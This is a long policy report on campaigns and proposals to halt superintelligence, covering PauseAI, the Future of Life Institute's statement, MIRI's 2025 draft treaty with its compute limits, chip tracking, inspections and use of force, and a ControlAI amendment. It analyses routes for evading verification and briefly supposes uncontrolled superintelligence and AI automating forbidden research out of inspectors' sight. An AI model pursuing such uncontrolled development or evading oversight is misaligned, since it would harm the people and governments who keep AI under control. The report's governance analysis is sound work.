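PauseAI UK proposed and helped to organise a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. In 2026 it was preparing amendments to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, one of which would create a way to report cyberattacks that use AI in new ways to the AI Security Institute. It also began campaigning for a law making developers liable for harm their AI causes. It considered this the most useful measure Britain could realistically pass soon, although neither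 the law nor the reporting amendment would stop anyone from training a larger model.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which was by then also funding PauseAI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence asking for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The institute was trying to show how many people opposed superintelligence itself. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

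By July 2026 at least 71,390 people had signed the petition, 5,000 of them through a copy run by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

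The Institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This supports the statement fairly directly. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, went further, saying that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development, so it may include people who were undecided or wanted only modest rules.

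Before putting the sentence into law, a legislator would have to settle which scientists count towards a consensus and how large a majority they need. Other open questions are whether public support means a poll, an election or a referendum, and whether the public in one country could decide for the rest. The legislator would also have to choose a definition. The introduction to the statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most". A system could meet the second definition years before the first, so a company might break a law that used the second while complying with one that used the first.

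Signatories also disagreed about what they were supporting. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Tegmark said experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Both readings fit the sentence, which probably helped it attract so many signatures.

### Why campaigners keep their demands short

The Institute's stated aim was to create common knowledge, meaning that people who worried about superintelligence would learn how many others did too. A short statement suits that aim, because a compute threshold, an inspection agency and a schedule of fines would each have given somebody a reason not to sign. Bannon and Rice, for example, would be unlikely to agree on how much power to give an international inspector.

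PauseAI gives a similar reason for concentrating on one demand, arguing that a movement cannot rally around a carefully hedged set of policy options. It also believes that expert briefings and policy proposals are needed but will not be enough while legislators feel no pressure from voters. Its example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support. According to PauseAI, volunteers had planned a demonstration outside the parliament to ask the European Union to open treaty negotiations.

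A general demand can lead a legislator to make a specific proposal. After the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the parliament, suggested extending the act's code of practice towards restrictions on developing models beyond certain levels of ability. Unlike most legislators, he already had an AI law to build on and knew it well.

PauseAI US expects much of its effect to be indirect. *Donate to help pause AI* argues that asking for a halt widens the range of policies people consider reasonable, which makes other bold measures more achievable. This may be right, but it is hard to test because supporters could credit almost any later AI law to the campaign.

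PauseAI has also had little money for drafting. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, across more than 15 countries. It advertised for a policy director in September 2025, and in mid-2026 that job was still among the posts it would fill if its income reached about $1 million a year.

Critics think short demands leave out the part that matters. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, objected that the statement on superintelligence was too vague to turn into policy. One practical difficulty is that scientists may need to experiment on very advanced systems before they can agree that superintelligence is safe, and a law would have to say who could run those experiments. The statement does not address that question, which the treaty drafters of 2023 had to confront. They gave different answers about an international laboratory.

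Short demands can also attract people who want something else. At the Washington conference, one organiser described passers-by who asked whether a petition was for or against AI and signed as soon as they heard it was against. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of its recruits cared much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI. These people increase the support legislators see, but they may lose interest once the demand becomes a treaty about chips and training runs.

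Friends of the Earth avoided much of this trouble in 2005 by pairing its short motion with a draft bill, so ministers could see what a law might contain. PauseAI relies on other groups for the longer text, and its British chapter generally defers to MIRI on draft treaties and the details of enforcement. This division of labour is efficient for a small organisation, but PauseAI's 2025 proposal restricted training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while MIRI's draft bans it above 10²⁴. A legislator who accepted PauseAI's figure would still have to be persuaded to accept a limit ten times lower.

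## MIRI's draft agreement of 2025 and what it forbids

MIRI published two versions of a treaty against superintelligence in the autumn of 2025. Both keep the compute limit of the 2023 drafts and add controls on chips and research.

The September version accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for an international ban on superintelligence. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, turns that demand into 15 articles, with notes on the reasoning and on precedents from arms control. Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team had presented unfinished work on the treaty in August, in a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

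On 18 November Scher and three colleagues, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published a revised text in a report that defends it. The proceedings of a conference on AI safety and ethics included the report in July 2026, but without its appendices, one of which contains the treaty's articles.

### Why MIRI wrote a treaty

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of the US House and Senate, among others, had asked MIRI which legislative proposals would help. It does not name the members. MIRI thought it could either suggest modest laws that Congress might pass soon or describe measures that would be much harder to pass but would deal with the danger itself. It had far more to say about the harder measures.

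Legislators can introduce a bill but cannot negotiate with China. MIRI still offers them a treaty because it thinks a national law would achieve very little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they would probably gain a couple of years.

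The drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and warn that they may have made foolish mistakes. They call their numbers guesses and expect real negotiators to rewrite the text. They also leave many details to unwritten annexes, as the model nuclear convention does. They point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 left the details of nuclear inspections to separate agreements with each country. That is a fair defence for inspections, but it is less convincing for the definition of an AI chip, which they also leave partly to an annex even though several of the main obligations depend on it.

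### The purpose, and a definition nobody could test

Article I is almost the same in both versions. Each country would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence, each country would also have to forbid activities that "materially advance toward" it.

Both versions define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A court could hardly apply this definition, since only a catastrophe would prove conclusively that an AI met it. Both versions therefore require governments to presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. Officials would mostly enforce the numerical limits, so they would seldom need the definition.

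Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last decades. They suggest governments could lift it once alignment researchers had a several-year record of solving the problems they set themselves, and once experts agreed that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They describe the exact conditions as open to debate.

### Who would be in charge

The two versions differ most over who holds power. The September treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its 15-member council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, and would take most decisions by majority vote.

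The November agreement would give control to an Executive Council that initially consists of only the United States and China. Both would have to agree before the council could act, and either could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would set the technical rules and coordinate inspections. The head of that body could change a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

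This is more realistic than majority voting, because a majority of smaller countries could not force Washington or Beijing to accept a decision. But the other countries that joined would have to obey limits they had no vote on. The council could add members later, but Britain and Canada, where ControlAI has collected most of its pledges, would start without a seat. Either Washington or Beijing could also veto a tighter limit that the other considered urgent.

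Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips, and China would not accept it as a party. The drafters suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

### The limits on training

The training limits are the same in both versions. Nobody could train a new model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, but anyone could carry out a smaller run without telling the authorities.

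A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training done after a model's main run. It also covers any new training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not recover the downloaded copies, so the agreement lets people keep using these models and forbids only large modifications. The compute cap treaty of 2023 would have banned possession of such models.

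MIRI also closed the loophole in the 2023 treaty's definition of FLOP. Both new versions count operations in two ways, as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations and in whatever format the developer used, and take the higher figure, so a company could not get under the limit by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

The September treaty requires a developer's government to report a run in the monitored range to the agency in advance and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The developer can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. Under the much stricter November agreement, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. A Brazilian hospital that wanted to train a fairly large diagnostic model might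 therefore need permission from two foreign governments, unless the technical body had granted an exemption for medical work.

The ban starts at a low level, 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as much compute for its R1 model. Like Miotti in 2023, the drafters chose to limit compute because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training. They also accept that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

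MIRI calls its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble, and it has become riskier since it was chosen. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after November 2025, and the first of those years has passed. It used an estimate that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today would produce roughly what 3 × 10²⁴ produced a year ago. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to match an existing model might be falling 60-fold a year. If so, a run at the limit would now match one of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier, about three times the estimated compute for GPT-4. MIRI nevertheless kept the limits unchanged in its May 2026 summary of the agreement.

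### Finding and registering the chips

Inspectors need to know where the chips are to enforce a limit on training. Both versions therefore cover any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Sixteen is twice the number that Yudkowsky and Soares had called clearly safe in their book. Chips in different buildings count as a single cluster if a fast enough connection links them or they work on the same job.

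Each country would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find all its clusters above this size and bring them into declared facilities. By the same deadline it would have to submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected, and then update it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice. The November agreement also requires the technical body's approval for the move, while the September treaty only lets the agency watch it. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

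Officials would also track new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy these chips, which would give them a reason to join.

Companies would keep ownership of their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, under monitoring, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

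The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the drafters' assessment. Scher and colleagues think governments could fairly easily find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. They considered starting with sites of more than 100,000 chips and working down in stages, but this would give a dishonest government more time to hide the smaller ones.

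### How long a forbidden run would take

The limits on chips and training work together because a smaller cluster takes longer to reach a given amount of computation. Suppose that an H100 manages 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Sixteen of them would then take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, while a thousand would take about seven hours.

| Total training compute | What both versions forbid or require above it | Time with 16 H100s | Time with 1,000 H100s |
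|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training new models | 5 years | 29 days |

If governments limited only training, someone with a thousand hidden chips could break the ban in a month. Inspectors can't see from outside a building how many operations its chips have performed, so they need to know where the chips are. Registering chips without limiting training would show who could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the owner of a thousand registered chips could legally complete one every month. With both rules, inspectors can watch the clusters large enough to break the ban quickly, and clusters too small to register would need years to break it.

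The margin is smaller under the drafters' own assumptions, which are that a developer uses 8-bit numbers, doubling an H100's speed, and gets 50% of the chips' maximum performance. Sixteen chips would then reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Two years is still a long time to keep an illegal run going, and the model would probably be out of date by the end.

The limit on post-training is the agreement's weak point. On the drafters' assumptions, 16 unregistered chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. Somebody could download an existing powerful model and illegally improve it without owning enough chips to have to register. Lowering the registration threshold would help, but the drafters already doubt that governments can reliably find clusters of 16 chips.

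### Why the agreement restricts research

All these times assume that training methods stay the same. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third every year, it will fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. If the 60-fold estimate is right, that fall would take less than 14 months. After it, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today with 10²², which is the most that anyone may use without permission. Sixteen unregistered chips could do it in 18 days instead of five years.

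The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt whether governments could do that and think it would be wrong to try. They also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the compute limits useful.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A similar discovery during the halt, or a completely different approach to AI that needed far less compute, could make the limits unsafe before anybody noticed.

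The November agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- ways of spreading training across many places so that developers could build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
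- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Funding, teaching or publishing banned research would also be prohibited. Each country would set its own penalties, which would have to be severe enough to deter its researchers.

### Why research is the hardest part to define

An inspector can count chips and operations, but judging whether an idea is illegal requires predicting its consequences, which even the researchers often cannot do. The November agreement permits research on a specific application as long as it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. Google's engineers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages. Their project would have looked like permitted research, yet it turned out to be the most important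 advance in general-purpose AI of its decade.

The agreement doesn't define "significantly" or "dramatically" numerically, although it uses many numbers elsewhere, and this makes it harder to tell what research is banned. A method that cuts training costs by 20% is probably legal, but four such methods together would cut them by nearly 60%. Officials could test whether a technique for one subject also works in an unrelated one, but only after somebody had done the research.

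The September treaty is easier to apply because it is much broader. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, in which computers learn from data. A programmer who made an existing chatbot cheaper to run could therefore need permission, and so could an academic working on a harmless, old-fashioned system of logical rules. The November version does not restrict most of that work, but it leaves much more to officials' judgment.

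The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an American precedent for restricting research. Under the Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The government went to court in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech. AI research would be harder to control in this way because much of it is already public and many more people work on it.

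The approved list of techniques is the most practical part of the research rules. For a monitored run, an inspector would only need to check whether a new method was on the list, not judge whether it was dangerous. But the list has not been written, and it would not apply to runs below 10²² FLOP, where developers could still try out banned ideas without an inspector seeing the code.

### What would stay legal

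People could keep using the AI systems that existed when the agreement took effect, including those far above the training limits. A company could still offer its current chatbot, for example, but could not train a much larger successor. Users could also keep looking for better ways to prompt an old model, since prompting does not change the model.

The November agreement encourages research on particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing illness, discovering drugs, modelling the climate and controlling robots for specific tasks. Both versions allow exemptions for activities such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. An exempt project could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The September treaty would require two thirds of the council to approve an exemption, while the November agreement would let the technical body grant one unless the United States or China objected.

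This ban is much narrower than a ban on all AI, but it would still have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would miss out on useful abilities that later models would have had, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that the United States would give up its lead. The value of AI companies depends heavily on the better models that investors expect them to build.

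The right to run existing systems is also conditional. If the technical body cannot confirm that a registered cluster is doing only permitted work, the owner must switch the chips off. People's access to AI would therefore depend on how well the inspections worked.

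## How MIRI's agreement would be checked and enforced, and the objections to it

To enforce the November agreement, governments would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what people do with them. They could track new chips fairly soon, but nobody has a reliable way to find a cluster that a government has hidden.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would compare the reports with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. Scher and colleagues also suggest buying chips from their owners, interviewing data-centre technicians, running sting operations against smugglers, and inspecting aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a large data centre. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

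The agreement gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but an appendix to the same report allows two years for the smallest ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what sites of different sizes look like from outside. The table sets its findings beside the appendix's timetable and the drafters' estimates of how quickly each site could reach the training ban's threshold.

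| H100-equivalents at one site | Target for finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What it looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | Day 100 | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive |

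Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one public study, in which software examining satellite images found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Intelligence agencies may do better, but these results apply only when nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. On the drafters' assumptions, 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, about 15 times the estimated compute for GPT-4.

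Sales records would narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but about a million would still have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip also does not always reveal where it is. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) looks at whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal a cluster hidden on the seabed.

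### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

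*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Officials can already monitor factories and restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. A worldwide register of chips needs more engineering but no fundamental research. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips today. That may change, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Ansari warns that some of the better monitoring technology will take years to develop, and by then more countries may be able to make advanced chips.

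### Checking what the chips do

Much of the agreement's inspection system comes from arms control treaties. The agreement's opening commitment follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its factory monitoring resembles that of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and its equipment registers resemble those of the 1991 START I treaty. Its surprise inspections and much of its dispute procedure come from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

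Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far its operators have enriched their uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish a permitted computation from a prohibited one. They would have to watch the chips while they were working or find a trustworthy record of what the chips had done.

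The agreement allows inspectors to use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun jobs that operators have declared. They could also limit data centres to slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange much more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so a data centre with slow cables could run old models but not train large new ones.

Only the simplest of these checks are ready. Ansari rates visits by human inspectors as usable now. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Chips that securely count their own operations do not exist even as working prototypes. Ansari cites one estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

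*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper device that would sit on a data centre's connections to the outside world and record a digital fingerprint of everything that passed through, without revealing the contents to inspectors. Inspectors could later choose fingerprints at random and make the operator produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The device is still a design, though the researchers think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device could not monitor chips in a data centre that inspectors had not found.

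Until such tools work, the agreement depends on inspectors who live near data centres and visit them constantly. The American nuclear regulator sets a precedent by keeping two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this part of the problem solvable because owners would have to switch off any cluster that inspectors could not check. This is convincing technically, but a government might be reluctant to sign an agreement that could leave many of its data centres idle for years.

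### Surprise inspections and informants

Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in each country. These inspections would need little new technology. Once the council approved one, the host government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

The surprise inspections are politically weak because the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled these inspections, prevents this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. MIRI's drafters instead expect the two powers to check on each other independently. The Coalition Technical Body would have to give both of them all its information, and members would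 promise not to interfere with one another's spy satellites, as in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Informants might report violations that satellites miss. The agreement would cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped someone from reporting a violation, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Governments could pass such laws quickly, but a Chinese engineer on a secret military project would have to get out of China before asylum could help. An American engineer would face a similar problem if the US government were cheating.

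Restrictions on research would depend even more on informants. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher (2026) listed 28 possible methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and acknowledged that some were not ready. The drafters accept that a few people trying a different approach to AI on ordinary computers might escape notice.

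### The council's powers

The two-member council would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years and could dismiss that person at any time. The technical body would test models from approved training runs and use the results to propose new limits.

The council could also amend the agreement, and amendments would take effect for all members as soon as the United States and China agreed. Other countries could make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. A country that disliked an amendment would have to accept it or leave the agreement.

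A member that suspected another of cheating would start by asking for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the council could order more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. Because the council acts by consensus, it could not rule against the United States or China without that country's consent.

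### Force, outsiders and withdrawal

The agreement permits force. If a member had "credible evidence" that somebody was building superintelligence or was about to try, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. It would not need the council's permission, and the target could be inside or outside the agreement. The text presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an illegal training run might be enough to justify an attack.

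The draft sets limits on this power. Except in an emergency, a member would have to try other measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attack would have to be proportionate and stop when the threat ended, and the attacker could not use it to annex territory or overthrow a government. The attacker would also have to publish its reasons as soon as security allowed. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

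A country that stayed outside the agreement would have trouble buying even advanced chips that were not meant for AI. It could still rent AI computing in member countries under supervision, unless members decided to cut it off. According to MIRI's summary, members would not have to police outsiders themselves, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by those who did. This pressure could backfire. Ansari cites a theoretical study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's efforts to make its own chips.

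A country could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and surrendering or disabling its registered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack it afterwards if it pursued superintelligence. The drafters had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. But a superpower that had decided to leave would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres first. The drafters mention but did not include a stronger option, which would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters remotely.

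The agreement has no end date, and some people who accept the danger object that it also has no exit plan. The accompanying report suggests conditions for lifting the halt, but the agreement's articles do not contain them. The council would therefore have to decide later when superintelligence was safe to build and who should build it.

### Better algorithms and scattered training

Better algorithms would weaken the training limits over time. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes so quickly that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail". Mueller, another critic in the same review, says that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governments could regulate it only by controlling computing in general, which is unrealistic.

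Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. In one run the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which would make the training hard to recognise from network traffic. It is unclear whether this technique can produce the most advanced models, but a ban would encourage people to try. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that cheats would probably spread their training across many places. The technique also makes slow cables a less reliable way to prevent training.

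Scher and colleagues largely accept this objection, which is why their agreement would restrict research and let the technical body lower the limits. This is a reasonable response to future discoveries, but people will still know the methods that researchers have already published.

### Secret projects

Hidden chips would be most dangerous in the agreement's first few years. The drafters reply that even a secretive state project needs many workers, any of whom might report it, and that most of its chips would have passed through ordinary suppliers. If production monitoring worked, the project would also get no new chips, and AI chips typically last only a few years. The danger would therefore shrink over time, provided that the hidden cluster did not achieve its purpose first.

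In 2025 the drafters believed that large secret government data centres probably did not exist, but warned that countries might build them once they understood the strategic importance of superintelligence. That possibility is a good reason to start looking for chips before a treaty is ready. It also means that an open campaign for a treaty could give a suspicious government an incentive to hide chips.

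### Distrust between the United States and China

Cankaya and colleagues quote an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance, asked about pausing dangerous AI, worried that China would carry on and Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chinese leaders could have the same fear about the United States. Each government might prefer a halt to a race but still refuse to halt, because it would lose badly if only the other side cheated.

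Abecassis, one of the agreement's drafters, compares it to a defensive military coalition and notes that former enemies have formed such coalitions against an urgent common threat. The drafters propose starting with easier steps. The two governments could issue a joint declaration, then warn each other before large training runs, and test inspection methods before either had to give up anything important. Each would learn how far it could verify the other's promises.

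The comparison works only if both governments see superintelligence as a threat to both countries. If either leader thinks their own engineers could control it, secretly building it looks like a way to win, and no inspection system now available is good enough to remove that temptation.

### The danger of war

A strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. As precedents for force, the drafters cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These precedents do not address the risk well, because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons.

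The agreement would also leave little time for diplomacy if a country broke it. Countries would keep their chips, under monitoring, so a violator could begin a large training run almost immediately. Destroying the chips would give other countries much longer to react, perhaps a decade or more, because the violator would first have to rebuild the chip industry. Scher and colleagues decided that the benefits of running existing AI were worth the shorter warning.

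MIRI defends the clause on force by arguing that governments that understood the danger would use force anyway, so stating the conditions in advance is safer. Clear rules might deter a violator and make an attack easier to interpret. But an attacking country would judge its own evidence and could be wrong, as the United States was when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. A promise by members not to retaliate would not bind a country that had never joined, and might not restrain a member whose territory was under attack.

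### The price of a long halt

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies losing the products and discoveries that a halt would prevent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Most gave a lower figure. A halt could still be worthwhile at 1%, but decades of lost medical progress and a risk of war would be harder to justify.

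Critics also worry about who would control the halt. Ansari's review cites Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who support controls on compute but warn that intrusive ones could infringe civil liberties and entrench existing power. A corrupt government could use a register of chips against its opponents. Bernabei and colleagues describe resistance from countries that fear "AI protectionism" and American dominance. A council made up of the United States and China would also raise fears of Chinese dominance.

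The drafters reply that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards against abuse. Their comparison is fair if such obedient systems are possible, although they think companies are more likely to build one that nobody controls. But it does not justify leaving other countries without a vote, and the drafters could give them one without weakening the limits on AI.

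A shorter halt would have smaller drawbacks, and some researchers hope that AI could soon work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might not be capable enough to solve the problem and more capable ones might not be trustworthy. They accept that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that can last longer if researchers need more time.

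### Whether the plan would still be enough

The drafters believed their plan would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it in November 2025. That was optimistic even then. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), most plans for a halt rely on measures with low technological readiness. Inspectors could have made up for some of the missing technology by shutting down data centres, but only those they had found.

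The claim has become much harder to defend as AI has become more capable. In August 2025 the drafters thought that existing systems were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through ordinary use, so they restricted training but let people keep running old models. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. If training stopped tomorrow, a company could still use registered chips to run thousands of copies of an existing model and have them work on better algorithms.

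Scher and colleagues foresaw this possibility, writing that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. The agreement's research ban applies no matter who does the research, but its checks focus mainly on people. Interviews and employment records would not reveal a project in which AI did most of the work.

A new draft would therefore need to settle which existing models people could keep running and how much computing they could use for AI research. It would also need a way to recognise forbidden research among millions of ordinary requests. Slow cables would not help, because they prevent training but not inference. Many AI companies already monitor requests for signs that someone is making biological weapons, but the drafters did not know how thorough this was, and harmless programming can look much like AI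 research. Letting foreign officials inspect customers' requests would also be much more intrusive than letting them count chips.

The technology for checking inference is also immature. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes secure hardware that could prove which model produced an answer, but finds only partial support for it, from one vendor. Companies could adapt existing equipment within two or three years if a regulator required it. The hardware would help enforce a list of permitted models, but would not reveal whether someone was using a permitted model for forbidden research.

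Negotiators would have to reconsider the numerical limits too, since better algorithms now get a more capable model from the same amount of training. The drafters acknowledged that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and no state has proposed it since. In the meantime, they recommend that governments map the world's AI chips, fund research on verification, and set up a hotline between Washington and Beijing, none of which requires agreeing on a halt first.

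## ControlAI's amendment and bill for the UK, March to May 2026

In the spring of 2026, ControlAI gave British MPs an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, and a 42-clause bill that would ban superintelligence.

### A kill switch for data centres

The Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with ControlAI on the amendment and tabled it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in March 2026. The government had introduced the bill in November 2025 to give many data centres legal duties to protect their systems and report serious incidents, as Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains. The amendment's clause about shutting down data centres therefore fitted the bill's subject.

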